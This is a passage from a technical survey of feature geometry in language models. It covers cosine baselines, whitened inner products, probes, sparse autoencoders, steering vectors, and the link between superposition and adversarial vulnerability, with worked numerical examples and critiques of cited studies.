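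A few very large coordinates can have a similar effect. Suppose that activations have 4,096 entries of typical size 1, except for one entry that is always 100. That entry adds 10,000 to every dot product and the others add almost nothing on average, so the typical cosine is 10,000/14,095, or about 0.71. If the large entry is instead 100 in half of the activations and −100 in the rest, its average is near zero, so centring doesn't help, and the cosines are about 0.71 when the signs match and −0.71 when they don't. In a 2021 study of models such as BERT and GPT-2, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates often dominated the cosines. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation removes this effect but also changes all the other angles.

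### The choice of dot product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* that leaving the coordinates as they are is no less arbitrary than rescaling them in this way, because a model's predictions depend only on dot products between activations and output vectors, not on dot products between two output vectors.

If two tokens have the perpendicular output vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), the activation (2, 1) gives them scores of 3 and 1. Multiplying the first coordinate of every output vector by 3 and dividing the first coordinate of every activation by 3 changes the output vectors to (3, 1) and (3, −1) and the activation to (2/3, 1). The scores, and therefore the predictions, stay the same, but the cosine between the output vectors rises from 0 to 0.8.

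Many models multiply each coordinate of the final activation by a learned constant before applying the unembedding matrix, so a smaller constant can cancel out a larger column in the matrix. More generally, Park and colleagues show that we can multiply all output vectors by any invertible matrix A without changing the model's outputs, if we also multiply the activations by the inverse of A's transpose. The training objective has the same value for all these versions, so it gives no reason to prefer the angles in one of them.

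"The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models" proposes choosing a dot product that makes two concepts orthogonal when they can vary independently. Language and gender can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't, because a word can't change from English to both French and Russian at once.

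The new product of u and v is uᵀC⁻¹v, where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. In the example above, suppose that C starts as the identity matrix. After the stretch, C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the new product of (3, 1) and (3, −1) is 9/9 − 1/1 = 0, the same as before the stretch. Any other invertible A also leaves the new product unchanged.

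The inverse covariance comes from an assumption about randomly chosen tokens:

1. Let u and v be the output directions of two freely varying concepts, and write the unknown product as uᵀMv. The two concepts should be orthogonal, so uᵀMv = 0.
2. Park and colleagues prove that Mu is then the vector to add to an activation to change the first concept without changing the second.
3. They assume that the values of a random token along Mu and Mv are uncorrelated, which means that uᵀMCMv = 0.
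4. If M = C⁻¹, then MCM = M, and the conditions in steps 1 and 3 become the same.

Other choices of M also satisfy both conditions, and Park and colleagues have no principle for picking one, so they use the simplest. This is equivalent to transforming the output vectors so that they vary equally in every direction, called whitening, and then taking ordinary dot products. After whitening, a concept's readout direction and the direction to add to an activation are the same.

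They tested this on 27 concepts in Llama 2 7B, estimating each concept's direction by averaging the differences between pairs of words, such as "actor" and "actress". For 26 of the concepts, word pairs left out of the average lined up with the direction much better than random pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats". Under the new inner product, most pairs of concepts were nearly orthogonal, while related concepts, such as verb forms or languages, overlapped more.

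Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that whitening makes almost everything nearly orthogonal. Using code from a follow-up paper by Park's group, they found that words for joy were spread around zero on the sadness axis, although opposites should have negative values. Categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", also looked orthogonal. Animal categories looked orthogonal even when the researchers replaced the model's output vectors with random, untrained ones.

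If there are no more tokens than dimensions, whitening can make all the token vectors exactly perpendicular, and any invented categories will then show the predicted geometry. With more tokens than dimensions, the vectors are still nearly perpendicular by default, with overlaps of about 1/√d in d dimensions. Golechha and colleagues argue that only overlaps clearly below this level, which is 0.016 for Llama 2 7B, would be evidence of special structure.

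The blocks of related concepts are more informative than the zeros, but they also need a baseline. The French-to-German and French-to-Spanish directions are both computed by subtracting the vectors for French words. Even if the word vectors were random, the two directions would have a cosine of about 0.5 if both lists used the same French words.

Despite the objection, *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) still uses the method. It starts by subtracting a constant vector from the output vectors and applying Park and colleagues' transformation.

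Whether an angle is meaningful also depends on where in the model we measure it. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, ask which changes of coordinates at each place in a model leave its function unchanged. An attention layer compares tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query vector with another's key vector. In ordinary attention, we can multiply the queries by any invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose without changing the dot products. The angle between two keys therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of weights. KeyDiff, a 2025 method for saving memory, discards stored keys based on cosine similarity, so it could keep different tokens in two models that compute the same function.

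This change doesn't affect the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out measuring angles there. Rotating the stream doesn't rule it out either, because rotations preserve cosines. Yao and colleagues also accept that the angles in one trained model are facts about that model, but they argue that researchers must find the same angles in separately trained models before drawing any wider conclusion.

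### Angles without a list of features

We can compare the angles between known vectors with a suitable baseline to see whether the vectors are more or less spread out than expected by chance. But we can't use angles to count features whose directions are unknown, even if we measure every activation exactly.

In the earlier layer with 100,000 features along random directions, 20 features are active at once, each with the value 1, so each activation has a length of about √20. If two inputs have no active features in common, the dot product of their activations is the sum of 20 × 20 = 400 random overlaps. This sum has a standard deviation of √400/√d = 20/√d. Dividing by the product of the two lengths, about 20, gives a typical cosine of 1/√d.

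In a layer with only d perpendicular features, all active with random values centred on zero, the cosine between two activations also has a typical size of 1/√d. The angles are the same size in both layers, although one has about 24 times as many features as the other when d = 4,096.

Angles can still indicate how much two inputs have in common. In the first layer, two inputs that share 5 of their 20 active features have activations with a cosine of about 5/20 = 0.25, well above the background of 0.016. But we can't determine from the cosine alone which features they share, or whether they share five features or a single stronger one.

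## Finding feature directions with probes and sparse dictionaries

Researchers have no list of a model's features, so they estimate feature directions from the vectors the model produces. They can subtract one word's vector from another's, compare the activations of labelled texts, or search unlabelled activations for a set of directions from which each activation can be rebuilt using only a few. The last method can find features that nobody thought to label, but researchers disagree about what its results mean.

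### King − man + woman

In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues reported that subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". The additive model may explain this result. If "king" is the sum of a royal direction and a male direction, the arithmetic replaces the male direction with a female one and leaves the royal direction unchanged. The difference between the vectors for "woman" and "man" is then an estimate of a gender direction.

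The usual test ranks words by their cosine similarity to the result, excluding the three query words. Critics such as Tal Linzen objected that without this exclusion, the closest word is often one of those three.

A small example shows how "king" can rank first without the exclusion, even when the gender coordinate changes exactly as it should. Give each word four coordinates: royalty, gender, a part found only in "king" and a part found only in "queen". Let "king" be (1, 0.3, 0.5, 0) and "queen" be (1, −0.3, 0, 0.5), and suppose that "woman" minus "man" is exactly (0, −0.6, 0, 0). Then "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is (1, −0.3, 0.5, 0), which has a cosine of 0.87 with "king" and 0.81 with "queen". "King" ranks first because the result still contains the part found only in "king". But the arithmetic raised the cosine with "queen" from 0.68 to 0.81, and that increase is better evidence of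 a gender direction than the ranking.

Guha repeated the calculation on a language model's token embeddings, leaving out every token that contained "king", "woman" or "women". "Queen" and "girl" were among the 40 closest tokens, but "queen" was not first. Guha attributes this to the imprecision of vector arithmetic and still counts the result as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis. In a vocabulary of tens of thousands, a token is very unlikely to reach the top 40 by chance, but "queen" could be there because it is close to "king", and "girl" because it is close to "woman". Averaging over many word pairs and testing the resulting direction on new pairs, as Park and colleagues did for 27 concepts, gives stronger evidence.

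### Directions from labelled texts

To find a French direction, we can average the activations of French texts and subtract the average for other texts. In the additive model, this difference of means is

w_French + Σⱼ Δⱼwⱼ,

where Δⱼ is the difference in the average value of feature j between the two groups. The estimate is exact only if every other feature has the same average in both.

Suppose the French direction is (1, 0) and the cooking direction is (0, 1). If 80% of the French texts and 20% of the others are about cooking, the French texts average (1, 0.8) and the others average (0, 0.2). The difference between these averages is (1, 0.6), which is 31 degrees away from the French direction, even though the two feature directions are perpendicular.

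If cooking has the value 2 when present, the difference becomes (1, 1.2), and the tilt is 50 degrees. A threshold halfway between the two groups' average readings misclassifies every French text that isn't about cooking and every cooking text that isn't French. These make up only a fifth of the texts, so the readout would still look fairly accurate on similar data.

A linear probe is a readout direction trained to predict the label. Fitting it by least squares amounts to multiplying the difference of means by the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix, C. In the first example, C has 0.25 on the diagonal and 0.15 elsewhere, and the result is (4, 0), exactly along the French direction. The correction is only partial if the activations are noisy. With random noise of standard deviation 0.5 added to each coordinate, the best probe is proportional to (1, 0.37), a tilt of 20 degrees. Cooking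 gets some weight because the noisy French coordinate no longer fully determines whether a text is French, and cooking is evidence that it is. The probe would do worse on texts in which the two features were unrelated.

Even when the features are uncorrelated, a probe can differ from the feature direction if the features' directions overlap. In the tilted French and cooking example from the first section, if the features were independent, the difference of means would point along w₁, but a noiseless probe would point along r₁, 37 degrees away. Angles between probes are therefore angles between readout directions, and don't directly measure how much the feature directions overlap.

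*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) used a corrected difference of means to find directions for about 12,700 common words. For each word, Anthropic's model Claude wrote short passages that ended just before the word would appear. The researchers averaged the activations at the last position, subtracted the average for the other words and multiplied the difference by an inverse covariance matrix.

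The directions worked for words made of several tokens, such as "photosynthesis". But in early layers they sometimes indicated the model's eventual answer instead of the intermediate step the researchers were looking for. A direction fitted to predict a word can respond to anything that makes the word likely.

Balancing the texts for a correlated property keeps that property from skewing the probe's direction, but researchers can balance only the properties they have thought of. They also can't use probes to count the features in a layer, because probes test only for features that someone has labelled.

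### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a list of directions, called a dictionary, from activations without labels. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its standard form. For an activation h and a dictionary of M directions v₁, …, v_M, it computes

z = ReLU(Eh + b)

ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + … + z_M v_M.

The rows of the matrix E are readout directions, and b and c are learned constants. Each entry of z is called a latent, and ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The dictionary is often 16 to 64 times as large as d. Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the average of

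|h − ĥ|² + λ(z₁ + … + z_M).

The first term is the squared error, the second is a penalty on active latents, and λ sets the balance between them. Training usually keeps each dictionary direction at length 1. Otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by making the latents smaller and the directions longer.

The penalty also lowers the values of active latents. If a single feature has the value f, its latent z minimizes (f − z)² + λz, which gives z = f − λ/2. Newer versions replace the penalty with a limit on how many latents are active. TopK keeps a fixed number of the largest latents for each activation, BatchTopK keeps the largest ones across a batch of activations, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent.

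### Why sparsity is needed

Accurate reconstruction alone can't identify the feature directions. In a plane, the four directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) can rebuild every activation exactly, whatever the true features are.

Sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once, makes it possible to identify feature directions. Suppose a layer stores many features in a plane and only one is active at a time. Each activation then lies on a ray from the origin that points in the active feature's direction. If most of the features are active at once, the activations fill the plane and the rays are no longer visible.

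The penalty favors dictionaries whose directions lie along these rays. Suppose a feature with the direction (0.707, 0.707) is active alone with the value 1. A dictionary made of the axes needs two latents of 0.707, which gives a penalty of 1.41λ. A dictionary that contains the feature's own direction needs one latent of 1, which gives a penalty of λ. Both rebuild the activation exactly, so the second has the lower loss.

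The earlier compressed-sensing results don't guarantee that a sparse autoencoder will succeed, because they assume the feature directions are known, while the autoencoder has to learn both the directions and the feature values. Korznikov and colleagues note that learning both is computationally intractable in general, and that under weak assumptions the data don't determine a unique answer.

### Word senses and millions of latents

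Sanjeev Arora and colleagues applied a sparse dictionary to word embeddings in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses* (2018). They proposed that the vector for a word with several meanings is a weighted sum of one vector per meaning. To test this, they merged two unrelated words into one artificial word throughout a collection of text and trained new embeddings. The artificial word's vector was close to a weighted sum of the two words' original vectors.

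They then looked for a set of directions that could approximate every word's vector by combining at most five of them. About 2,000 directions were enough for 300-dimensional embeddings. The directions for "tie" included one for clothing and another for football scores. The artificial words are good evidence that meanings add together, because the researchers knew which two meanings each one combined. Since the researchers also chose the size of the dictionary, the 2,000 directions are weaker evidence of how many meanings there are.

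In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic trained three sparse autoencoders, with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, on a middle layer of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it changed what the model wrote. The directions at the smallest angles to this latent's direction included those for other San Francisco landmarks, so related meanings had similar directions.

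Guha treats these millions of latents as direct evidence of superposition, arguing that a layer with far fewer dimensions than features must hold the features along nearly orthogonal directions. If a layer with d dimensions has more than d directions, some must overlap, but the directions need not be nearly orthogonal or correspond to separate features.

### A dictionary can outgrow the features

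Olah's example of four colours and four shapes shows how a dictionary can have more directions than dimensions without any superposition. The eight features have perpendicular directions in eight dimensions, so a red square's activation is the red direction plus the square direction. A dictionary of the eight true directions represents this activation with two latents of 1, giving a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary of 16 directions, one for each coloured shape, uses a single latent of 1.41, giving a penalty of 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so training favours the 16 combinations over the eight features.

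With 1,000 colours and 1,000 shapes, the same preference gives a million directions in 2,000 dimensions. Two directions overlap by 0.5 if they share a colour or a shape, as 0.2% of pairs do. All other pairs are exactly perpendicular. The mean squared overlap is about 1/2,000, the same as for random directions. So, as with token vectors, finding millions of directions or angles concentrated near 90 degrees is not enough to show that the features outnumber the dimensions.

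Larger dictionaries do divide latents in practice. Templeton and colleagues found that a San Francisco latent in their smallest dictionary corresponded to two latents in the next and eleven in the largest. Patrick Leask and colleagues found in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) that a specific latent can also combine broader concepts. They trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions found by the first, and it split a latent for Einstein into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They concluded that no single dictionary size gives the true units.

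A dictionary that is too small can merge features that often occur together. The sparsity penalty can also distort a feature that always accompanies another. Suppose that every text about the Beatles is also about music, and that the two features have perpendicular directions. In a Beatles text, separate latents incur a penalty of 2λ, while one latent along the sum of the two directions incurs 1.41λ. The music latent then stays off in Beatles texts, and the new Beatles direction has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the music direction.

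David Chanin and colleagues found latents in sparse dictionaries trained on language models that seemed to detect a word's first letter but stayed off for some words that began with it. They call this feature absorption. Because of absorption, the angles between dictionary directions reflect the sparsity penalty as well as the model.

The latents a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on its random starting weights. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents, only 30% of the latents matched between runs. They suggest treating a dictionary as a useful way to break down activations, without assuming that it is a complete list of the features the model uses. On this view, researchers can still use individual latents, but they can't treat the number of latents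 as the number of features.

### A test with known directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders can recover directions known in advance. They generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 features active in each. They gave the autoencoders the correct size and sparsity, with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at once.

When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions. The other three designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka, which nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones) recovered almost none. BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Yet these three designs explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which researchers might take as a sign of success.

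When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions and the other three recovered 7–9%. The recovered features were mostly common ones, because rare features contribute little to the average error.

This is a severe test because with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, the interference in a matched readout is typically about 0.45, almost half of a typical feature's value. In 2,304 dimensions, the width of Google's Gemma 2 2B, it would be about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues argue that real activations would be harder because their features are correlated, but the extra width should make them easier. TopK's near-perfect result shows that the activations contained enough information to find the directions. The experiment establishes that an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well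 without finding the right directions, but it doesn't measure how often autoencoders fail in language models.

### Dictionaries held near a random start

The true directions are unknown in language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared trained dictionaries with partly random ones. They used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 directions, 32 for each dimension. In one version, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values and trained only the readouts. In another, they fixed the readouts and trained the dictionary. In a third, they let each dictionary direction change during training but kept its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or higher.

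The table gives the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents. The probing score is how accurately the single best latent detects a labelled concept, and guessing gives 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing latents can alter one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, without altering others.

| Version | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
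| Directions kept near start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random readouts | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues also had a language model describe 200 latents based on the texts that activated them most. A second model then used each description to predict which other texts would activate the latent. Its predictions were right 90% of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88% of the time for the one kept close to its initial values.

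They correctly conclude that these tests can't prove a dictionary has found meaningful features, but the comparisons differ in what they imply about directions.

A direction that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random start can still turn by up to 37 degrees. It can turn toward any feature and reach an overlap of 0.6 with it, while random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate a probability below 10⁻³¹⁵ that any of the random starts lies within a cosine of 0.8 of a given feature. This rules out a constrained direction starting close to the feature by luck, but it doesn't rule out the direction learning a large part of the feature during training. Even a limit of 0.95 allows an overlap of 0.31. With that limit, the probing score was 0.64 and the editing score was 0.68.

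Fixed random directions are a cleaner comparison because training can't change them. They lose much more of the variance, and their editing score is close to 0.5. An edit that does nothing would also score 0.5, because the score is the average of how often the edit changes the intended fact (never, in this case) and how often it preserves the others (always). The random directions' probing score is high, but this is weak evidence about the dictionary directions because probing uses only the latents, which depend on the trained readouts. Korznikov and colleagues point out that when the readouts are random instead, some of the tens of thousands of latents will match a concept by chance.

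The trained versions performed better overall than the partly random ones. Across three layers in two models, they explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and scored significantly higher in 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. But at a later layer of Gemma, every version had an editing score of about 0.5, so that test could not distinguish a trained dictionary from no edit.

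A trained dictionary can inherit near-orthogonality from its starting weights, because random directions are nearly perpendicular before training begins. In the same experiments, an unconstrained JumpReLU autoencoder reached an explained variance of 0.82 after a tenth of the training, compared with 0.86 at the end. At that point, most of its directions still had cosines of around 0.8 with their random starts. The angles in a trained dictionary are therefore evidence about the model only if they differ from those in a dictionary trained from the same start on activations without the proposed features.

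One defence of sparse autoencoders is that features may correspond to groups of latents instead of single ones. Korznikov and colleagues tested a limited version of this idea by probing with the five best latents together. The fully trained dictionaries beat the best partly random ones by only 3% to 8%. They still present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate sparse autoencoders, not of the method itself. They think a new design that clearly beat the random versions would give stronger evidence of real features. Shi and colleagues add that recovered features have been useful for detecting concepts and intervening on models in particular settings, uses that don't require a complete or unique dictionary.

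### A direction for every token

Gurnee and colleagues also found directions without training a dictionary, using a method called the Jacobian lens. At each layer, they calculated how a small change in the activation would change the final layer's activation, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging these effects over 1,000 prompts gives a d × d matrix J for each layer. If U is the unembedding matrix, each row of UJ is a readout direction for one token. The dot product of this direction with an activation estimates how much the activation raises the token's score, now or later in the text.

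These lens vectors don't depend on a random initialization, because no dictionary is trained. There is one for each token in the vocabulary, so their number doesn't measure how many features the model has either. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, an activation can be written as a sum of lens vectors in many ways, and Gurnee and colleagues again needed sparsity to choose among them. They added vectors one at a time and stopped when the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a vector from a random set would.

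In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this gave a median of about 25 active lens vectors in the middle layers. Together they explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what random vectors explained, but they had a disproportionately large effect on what the model reported. The researchers split the activation pattern for a concept into a part made of lens vectors and a remainder with about 93% of the variance. Swapping the lens-vector part for that of another concept brought the new concept into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%.

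The 25 vectors may not be 25 separate features. After the model had read only "shark" in a list of animals, the lens also gave high readings for "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". Only one or two of the words already read had high readings at any one layer when the list's words were unrelated, but when the list came from a single category, most of the category had high readings, including words that hadn't appeared yet. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this as the model representing the shared category through many token directions. In the additive model, one "animal" feature whose direction overlaps many readouts would produce the same pattern.

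The angles between lens vectors also change with depth. In early layers, a small fraction of the dimensions accounts for most of the variation among the vectors. About a third of the way through the model, the vectors spread out to span most of the residual stream. The cosine between a token's lens vector and its unembedding vector is near zero in early layers and rises to about 0.7 by the middle of the model. A token's unembedding vector is therefore a poor guide to its readout direction in early layers, and angles measured between unembedding vectors may not hold there.

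Gurnee and colleagues then compared the lens with a sparse autoencoder of about a million latents. After excluding latents that mainly promoted the next token, they found that about 15% of the dictionary directions were closely tied to a small set of lens vectors at the layer where the two methods agreed most. Many of the others tracked syntax or bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation.

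They also measured how strongly the next layer of neurons responds to each direction compared with a random one. Lens vectors produced up to about ten times the response that random directions did. The dictionary directions most closely tied to the lens were also strongly amplified, in some layers more than the lens vectors. This amplification is better evidence for those directions than a good reconstruction score, because the test includes a random baseline and the response comes from the model's own weights.

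The half of the dictionary least tied to the lens produced about the same response as random directions. Those latents aren't necessarily artefacts, because the directions along which individual neurons write to the residual stream also scored about the same as random ones, and the model certainly uses those. The test also applies each direction alone, while a real activation contains many features at once and a neuron's response depends on all of them.

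## Changing activations along a direction

Researchers can check whether a network uses a readable direction by changing an activation along that direction while the network runs and seeing whether the output changes. These experiments can also test the geometry of the directions, because if directions overlap, changing one feature should disturb others by an amount we can calculate.

### Adding a direction and projecting one out

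Steering means adding a multiple of a vector v to the activation, so that h becomes h + αv. A later neuron that reads feature j along rⱼ then receives

rⱼ · (h + αv) = rⱼ · h + α (rⱼ · v).

If v is the direction of feature i and feature j has a matched readout, adding αv shifts the reading of feature j by α times the overlap of the two directions. In the tilted French and cooking example, the overlap is 0.6, so adding 2w₁ to make a text more French also raises the cooking reading by 1.2.

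This side effect disappears if the network reads cooking along a direction perpendicular to w₁, such as r₂ = (−0.884, 0.884). The overlap between two feature directions therefore predicts side effects only when the network reads each feature along that feature's own direction.

With corrected readouts like r₂, the best direction for detecting a feature can be a poor one to add. The noiseless French probe is r₁ = (1.237, 0.177). Adding it raises the French reading by r₁ · r₁ = 1.56 but also lowers the cooking reading by 0.94. Adding w₁ raises the French reading by 1 and doesn't change the cooking reading.

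To remove a feature, researchers project its direction out of the activation. For a unit vector v, this gives

h′ = h − (v · h) v,

which has a dot product of zero with v. For the earlier text with h = 2w₁ + w₂, whose matched French reading is 2.6, projecting out w₁ leaves w₂ − 0.6w₁. The accurate readout r₁ now gives a French value of −0.6 instead of 0, because the projection also removed the part of cooking that lies along w₁. If the output changes after a projection, the network was using something along that direction, but it could be any feature that overlaps it.

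### How large the side effects should be

In the layer described earlier, with 100,000 features along random directions in 4,096 dimensions, 20 active features of value 1 give an activation a length of about 4.5. Adding α times one feature's direction shifts every other matched reading by a random amount of typical size α/64. If the added vector is as long as the activation, the shifts are about 0.07, and a threshold of 0.5 still separates active from inactive features almost perfectly. At α = 10, about 175 inactive features exceed this threshold, and at α = 20 about 6,000 do. Random overlaps should therefore cause little damage under moderate steering, but the damage should increase rapidly beyond that.

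Strong steering would do damage even without overlaps. Most transformers rescale the activation to a fixed length before each layer uses it. At α = 10, the steered activation has a length of about 11, so rescaling it to 4.5 multiplies every feature's contribution by 0.41. About 18 of the 20 active features then fall below the threshold, and nearly all the false readings disappear. A drop in quality as α grows therefore doesn't by itself show that overlaps are responsible.

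Measuring readings at the steered layer can't settle the question either, because they shift as the definition of a dot product requires. A real test would use the overlaps to predict which behaviours should change and by how much, then compare the prediction with the model's output.

### Steering language models

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to control character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method starts from a plain-language description of a trait and computes the difference between the mean activations of two contrasting groups. Subtracting a multiple of the vector suppresses the trait, which could counter unwanted changes from fine-tuning (further training of a finished model). Researchers can also use the vectors to monitor traits. Later work extracted ten vectors, one for each end of the "Big Five"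 personality dimensions, and combined them to control several traits at once.

These uses depend on the directions having an effect, but they don't test whether side effects match the overlaps between directions. That would require measuring how much each untargeted trait changes and comparing those changes with the overlaps. A side effect could also come from how the vector was estimated, since a difference of means also includes anything else that differs between the groups, such as response length.

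In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared ways of detecting and steering 500 concepts at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They gave the supervised methods 144 labelled examples per concept. The detection test included difficult negatives, such as texts that used a related word in another sense. To test steering, they had the models answer ten ordinary instructions per concept at 14 steering strengths. They used half of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to evaluate it.

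A language model judge gave each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The detection score is the chance that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than one without it, and guessing gives 0.5. The table shows averages over the four layers.

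| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One vector trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, best-detecting latent | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Probes detected concepts about as well as any method but steered worse than most. Picking the latent that best detected each concept greatly improved the sparse autoencoder's detection score without improving its steering. The r₁ example shows one way this can happen, but the benchmark doesn't establish that it is the reason.

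Wu and colleagues also found that stronger steering always made the models follow instructions less well. In the earlier layers, the concept score rose and then fell as strength increased. They compared steering strengths and methods but didn't examine whether the damage to instruction following was related to overlaps between directions.

The low scores for sparse autoencoders may partly reflect poor labels. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, matched latents to users' tags on Stack Exchange posts, then steered Gemma 2 9B by fixing one latent at a chosen value. This adds a multiple of that latent's dictionary direction to the activation, because the method keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They chose the strength separately for each latent.

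On several of the forums, steering came close to the benchmark's published score for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the weights, but it fell short of prompting. The LoRA score came from the original concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the original ones, so simpler concepts may explain part of steering's gain. But steering nearly matched prompting on including the concept, which suggests that the better labels helped too. Jørgensen and Hansen still describe steering as "controlled damage" to the model. Neither their results nor those of Wu and colleagues establish whether overlaps cause this damage.

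### Attacks that exploit overlaps

Adversarial examples allow a more direct test. Ordinary inputs rarely activate the combination of features that interferes most with a given reading, but an attacker can look for a small change to the input that activates it.

Suppose the attacker can change the feature values by any list δ of length η. The matched reading of feature i changes by Σⱼ δⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ), which is the dot product of δ with row i of the overlap table WᵀW. For a fixed length, it is largest when δ is proportional to that row. If all the directions have length 1, the largest change is

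η √(Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²) = η / √Dᵢ,

where Dᵢ is the fraction of a dimension that feature i receives. The squared error is η²/Dᵢ, so it grows in proportion to the number of features per dimension.

In the layer with 100,000 features, the square root is about 5. A change of length 0.1, about 2% of the length of the list of feature values, can therefore move one reading by 0.5, enough to make an absent feature read as present. This can happen even though almost every feature changes by only about 0.0003.

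Elhage and colleagues attacked their toy networks in this way. They calculated the most harmful change for each feature, then used the one that did the most harm overall. Vulnerability rose more than threefold as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. This is good evidence for the mechanism in a network whose features are known, but the attacks change the feature values directly, whereas a real attacker changes pixels or words.

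Stevinson and colleagues trained networks to pick the class with the most evidence. Each input x contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the network compresses x into h = Ex, then scores class c as w_c · h. The correct class is always known, so an attack counts as successful only if it changes the network's answer without changing the correct answer.

To raise the score of class a relative to class b, an input change δ should maximize

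(w_a − w_b) · Eδ = δ · Eᵀ(w_a − w_b).

The attack's best change of a given length points along Eᵀ(w_a − w_b). Training made the columns of E roughly match the class readouts, so the change to each piece of evidence depends on how its class's direction overlaps with w_a − w_b. The attack therefore alters evidence for classes that seem unrelated to a or b.

Attacks found by following the gradient had a cosine similarity of 0.97 with the predicted direction for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Because the network is linear, the gradient of the difference between the two scores is exactly the predicted direction, so a gradient search should find something close to it.

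In the control experiments, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded when the network had one dimension per class. The learned directions were perpendicular, so any change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Adding classes without adding dimensions made the networks steadily less robust. When the researchers kept one class perpendicular to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

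The geometry also explained when an attack on one network worked on another. If two networks' directions differ only by a rotation, the overlaps between them are the same, so the same attacks work best on both networks. As stronger correlations in the inputs led separately trained networks to arrange their directions more similarly, the success rate of transferred attacks rose from 5% to 98%.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer before the class scores. They compared how much each attack changed the scores of uninvolved classes with the change predicted from the overlaps. For the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The high correlation in two dimensions may be partly because an attack there has few ways to move the activation other than the predicted one.

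Overlaps between classes can't fully explain why these classifiers are vulnerable to attacks. Shi and colleagues point out that the classifiers' robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer widened, even though the overlaps shrank. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, but they don't claim that it is necessary.

### Does training against attacks reduce superposition?

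If overlaps cause vulnerability, training a network on attacked inputs should reduce superposition. Two studies from 2025 disagree about whether it does.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, trained toy networks with 100 features and 20 dimensions. Under attacks like those of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability and features per dimension correlated at about 0.99. Adversarial training, with equal weight on clean and attacked inputs, lowered both. In one pair of networks, the average overlap was half as large after adversarial training. But vulnerability didn't depend only on features per dimension, since networks that stored features in opposite pairs were unusually robust.

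Gorton and Lewis then tested ResNet18, an image classifier whose features are unknown, using a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error as a proxy for superposition. With the number of active latents fixed, activations from more robust versions of ResNet18 were easier to reconstruct. They could think of no explanation other than less superposition. But activations in robust networks may vary in fewer independent ways, which would also make them easier to reconstruct.

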